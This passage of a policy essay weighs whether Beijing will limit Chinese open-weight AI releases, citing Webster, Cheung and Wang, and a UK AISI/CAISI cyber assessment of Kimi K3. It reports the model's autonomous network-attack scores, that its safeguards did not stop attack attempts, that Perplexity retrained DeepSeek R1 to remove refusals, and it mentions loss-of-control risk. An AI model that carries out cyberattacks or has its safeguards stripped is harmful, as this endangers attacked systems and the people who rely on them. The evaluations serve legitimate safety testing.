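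Webster doubts the common view that the Party will eventually ban open models because dissidents could use them to get around censorship and organise a revolt. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users, so officials could probably trace an AI-assisted campaign. The best models also need very expensive hardware, and developers train them to follow the political line. He adds that if discontent ever grew large enough to overwhelm the police, it would threaten the Party with or without AI.

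One of these reasons is weak. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, so anyone could download a capable Chinese model without much of its political training. But Beijing let DeepSeek keep publishing, which supports Webster's conclusion. Officials seem to rely more on their control of the internet than on a model's political training.

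Webster thinks cyberattacks could lead the state to stop a release. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos might help criminals or hostile states attack Chinese systems. If people blamed it for a catastrophe elsewhere, China's reputation would suffer, with recriminations he compares to those over Covid. In the South China Morning Post, Shen (2026) quotes a similar forecast from Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego. Witzke said that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

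Webster gives two reasons why this might happen later than people expect. China was already very vulnerable to the best foreign hackers, so a new model changes the kind of danger more than its size. An attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model, and Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos came from an expert team with plenty of both. So Beijing would have to believe that some group has the expertise, computing power and motive to attack China but lacks a good enough model.

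The Zhipu engineer interviewed in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) said that few people can run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which can, already has better ones. But attackers don't need to own the hardware, because they can use a model through a hosting company. If one host of Kimi K3 banned a customer for misuse, the customer could move to another.

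Webster's third hypothesis is that someone will show a model can help make a new pathogen or chemical weapon. Even a laboratory demonstration could alarm China's leaders. They could respond without a ban, for example by requiring developers to remove dangerous information from training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Chinese rules already cover many stages of a model's development, so officials could decide that such measures are enough.

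Some Chinese scholars want stricter limits. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li for a list of models that nobody may open-source. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters someone could use to find weaknesses in computer systems. The second condition would cover nearly every good coding model if officials applied it literally. A major state fund supported Huang's research, but the list is an academic proposal, not a draft law.

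Under the fourth hypothesis, Beijing can wait because Chinese models are some months behind American ones, so the Americans should meet any extraordinary danger first, such as loss of control or a model with unintended aims. Chinese officials could then block the next open release, or learn from the American response and ask for a specific fix. Webster also cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases while allowing others.

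If this hypothesis is right, promises about AGI are harder to rely on, because waiting is safe for Beijing only while someone else is ahead. If DeepSeek built the first model that could develop its own successor, Beijing would have no American experience to learn from and much more to lose by giving the model away. The state would therefore have the most reason to intervene when Liang's remark about the strongest model would matter most.

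If a Chinese company built its own version of Mythos, the government might want to use it privately for some time before letting anyone else have it, even if accidents were not a concern. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were worried that Washington might use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in Chinese software, according to Business Standard. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, has called for China to build a Chinese version.

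Webster ends by wondering whether waiting for Beijing to ban open models is the same kind of mistake foreign scholars made when they spent decades asking when a richer China would become democratic. His own list of triggers may reflect the worries of people in Washington more than those of officials in Beijing.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Kimi K3 was a fair test of Beijing's tolerance for cyber risk. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026. A week later, while the weights were still private, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

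The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The stages run from crashing the program, through reading and changing its memory, to running any code, which gives the attacker control. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the best models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

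The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws taken to full control, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

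Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real network because it had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the target.

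UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary, and they base their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, but the public versions keep those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models in what an ordinary criminal could use was smaller than these scores suggest.

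Cheung and Wang report that Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Either Beijing considered a model this strong acceptable, or it had no process for stopping one in time. Webster assumes Beijing considered it acceptable. The other explanation is unlikely, because the commerce ministry had met with AI companies in the preceding weeks.

This shows only that the threshold, if there is one, lies above Kimi K3. Moonshot also published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after weakening its hacking skills. So far, companies have dealt with the danger by changing the model, and the state has not visibly stopped a release.

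### What China would lose

China would lose some of the influence it is trying to build if its best models were closed. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with AI models in place of loans. They quote the legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries using Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

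Chinese companies would also lose customers if the state stopped open releases. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a Chinese company has to be open in order to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek or Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases.

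Openness also helps China cope with American chip controls, because outside developers can do some of the work that Chinese companies lack the chips for, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a published model. The US government has no way to control published weights comparable to its power to block chip sales. The Biden administration's 2025 export rule covered only closed weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

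Cheung and Wang add a security argument for open weights. A Chinese ministry, bank or military unit that has a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign provider can switch it off. On this view, open weights are a form of national independence, which makes Beijing's support for them less surprising.

These are good reasons to keep publishing capable models, but most of them don't require publishing the strongest. Many developing countries lack the machines to run a model with trillions of parameters. Chinese ministries could receive the weights privately, and chipmakers could work with them under a confidentiality agreement. The exception is competition with American companies on quality, since foreign developers will choose an open Chinese model over a closed American one only if it is nearly as good.

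Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judged that government support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open models, but saw no guarantee that it would continue. The state has not insisted on openness. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points to a line in the chair's statement from the July conference in Shanghai that asks governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. Beijing can stop a release, but nothing suggests that it would force a company to make one, so a founder who changes his mind about publishing a model does not need the state's consent.

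### Outcomes short of a ban

A complete ban on open models is the least likely result, because the state can address most of its concerns with milder measures. The Strategist expects that companies will keep publishing many models and tools but may withhold a frontier model of unprecedented power. Tang Jie of Zhipu expressed a similar view in People's Daily in May 2025, describing open and closed source as the industry's "two legs", which would together help the ecosystem develop and protect national security. This was a noticeably weaker endorsement of openness than his later memo to staff, which said that frontier capabilities should be as open as possible.

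Beijing could restrict the weights of the best models to users in China, as the legal experts' roundtable in May suggested for the most sensitive models. Foreigners could still pay to use these models through an API, which the October draft would leave uncontrolled. But weights that anyone in China can download will soon be abroad. To keep them in the country, the government would have to limit them to approved companies that promised not to pass them on. That would no longer be an open release in any useful sense, even if officials and executives still called it *kaiyuan*.

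Companies could also go further than removing some hacking skills and publish weaker versions of their models. ChinaTalk expects that some might design models just under the 2-trillion-parameter limit. A company could train a very large model for its own use and its API, then publish a smaller one distilled from it. Outsiders would still get a useful model, and the founder could still call his company open, though it would no longer publish its strongest model.

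A delay would be the easiest restriction to arrange and the hardest to notice. Moonshot waited 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and nobody thought it had broken a promise. Officials could use a gap like that to test a model or repair weaknesses in Chinese systems, and could extend it to several months for a more dangerous model. A smaller model that needed a licence only because of the draft's top-ten test might no longer need one by then, because competitors would have overtaken it.

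Liang gave his investors no date for publishing DeepSeek's strongest model, so a delay would not contradict what he said. But a delay would hurt outsiders more once models were developing their own successors.
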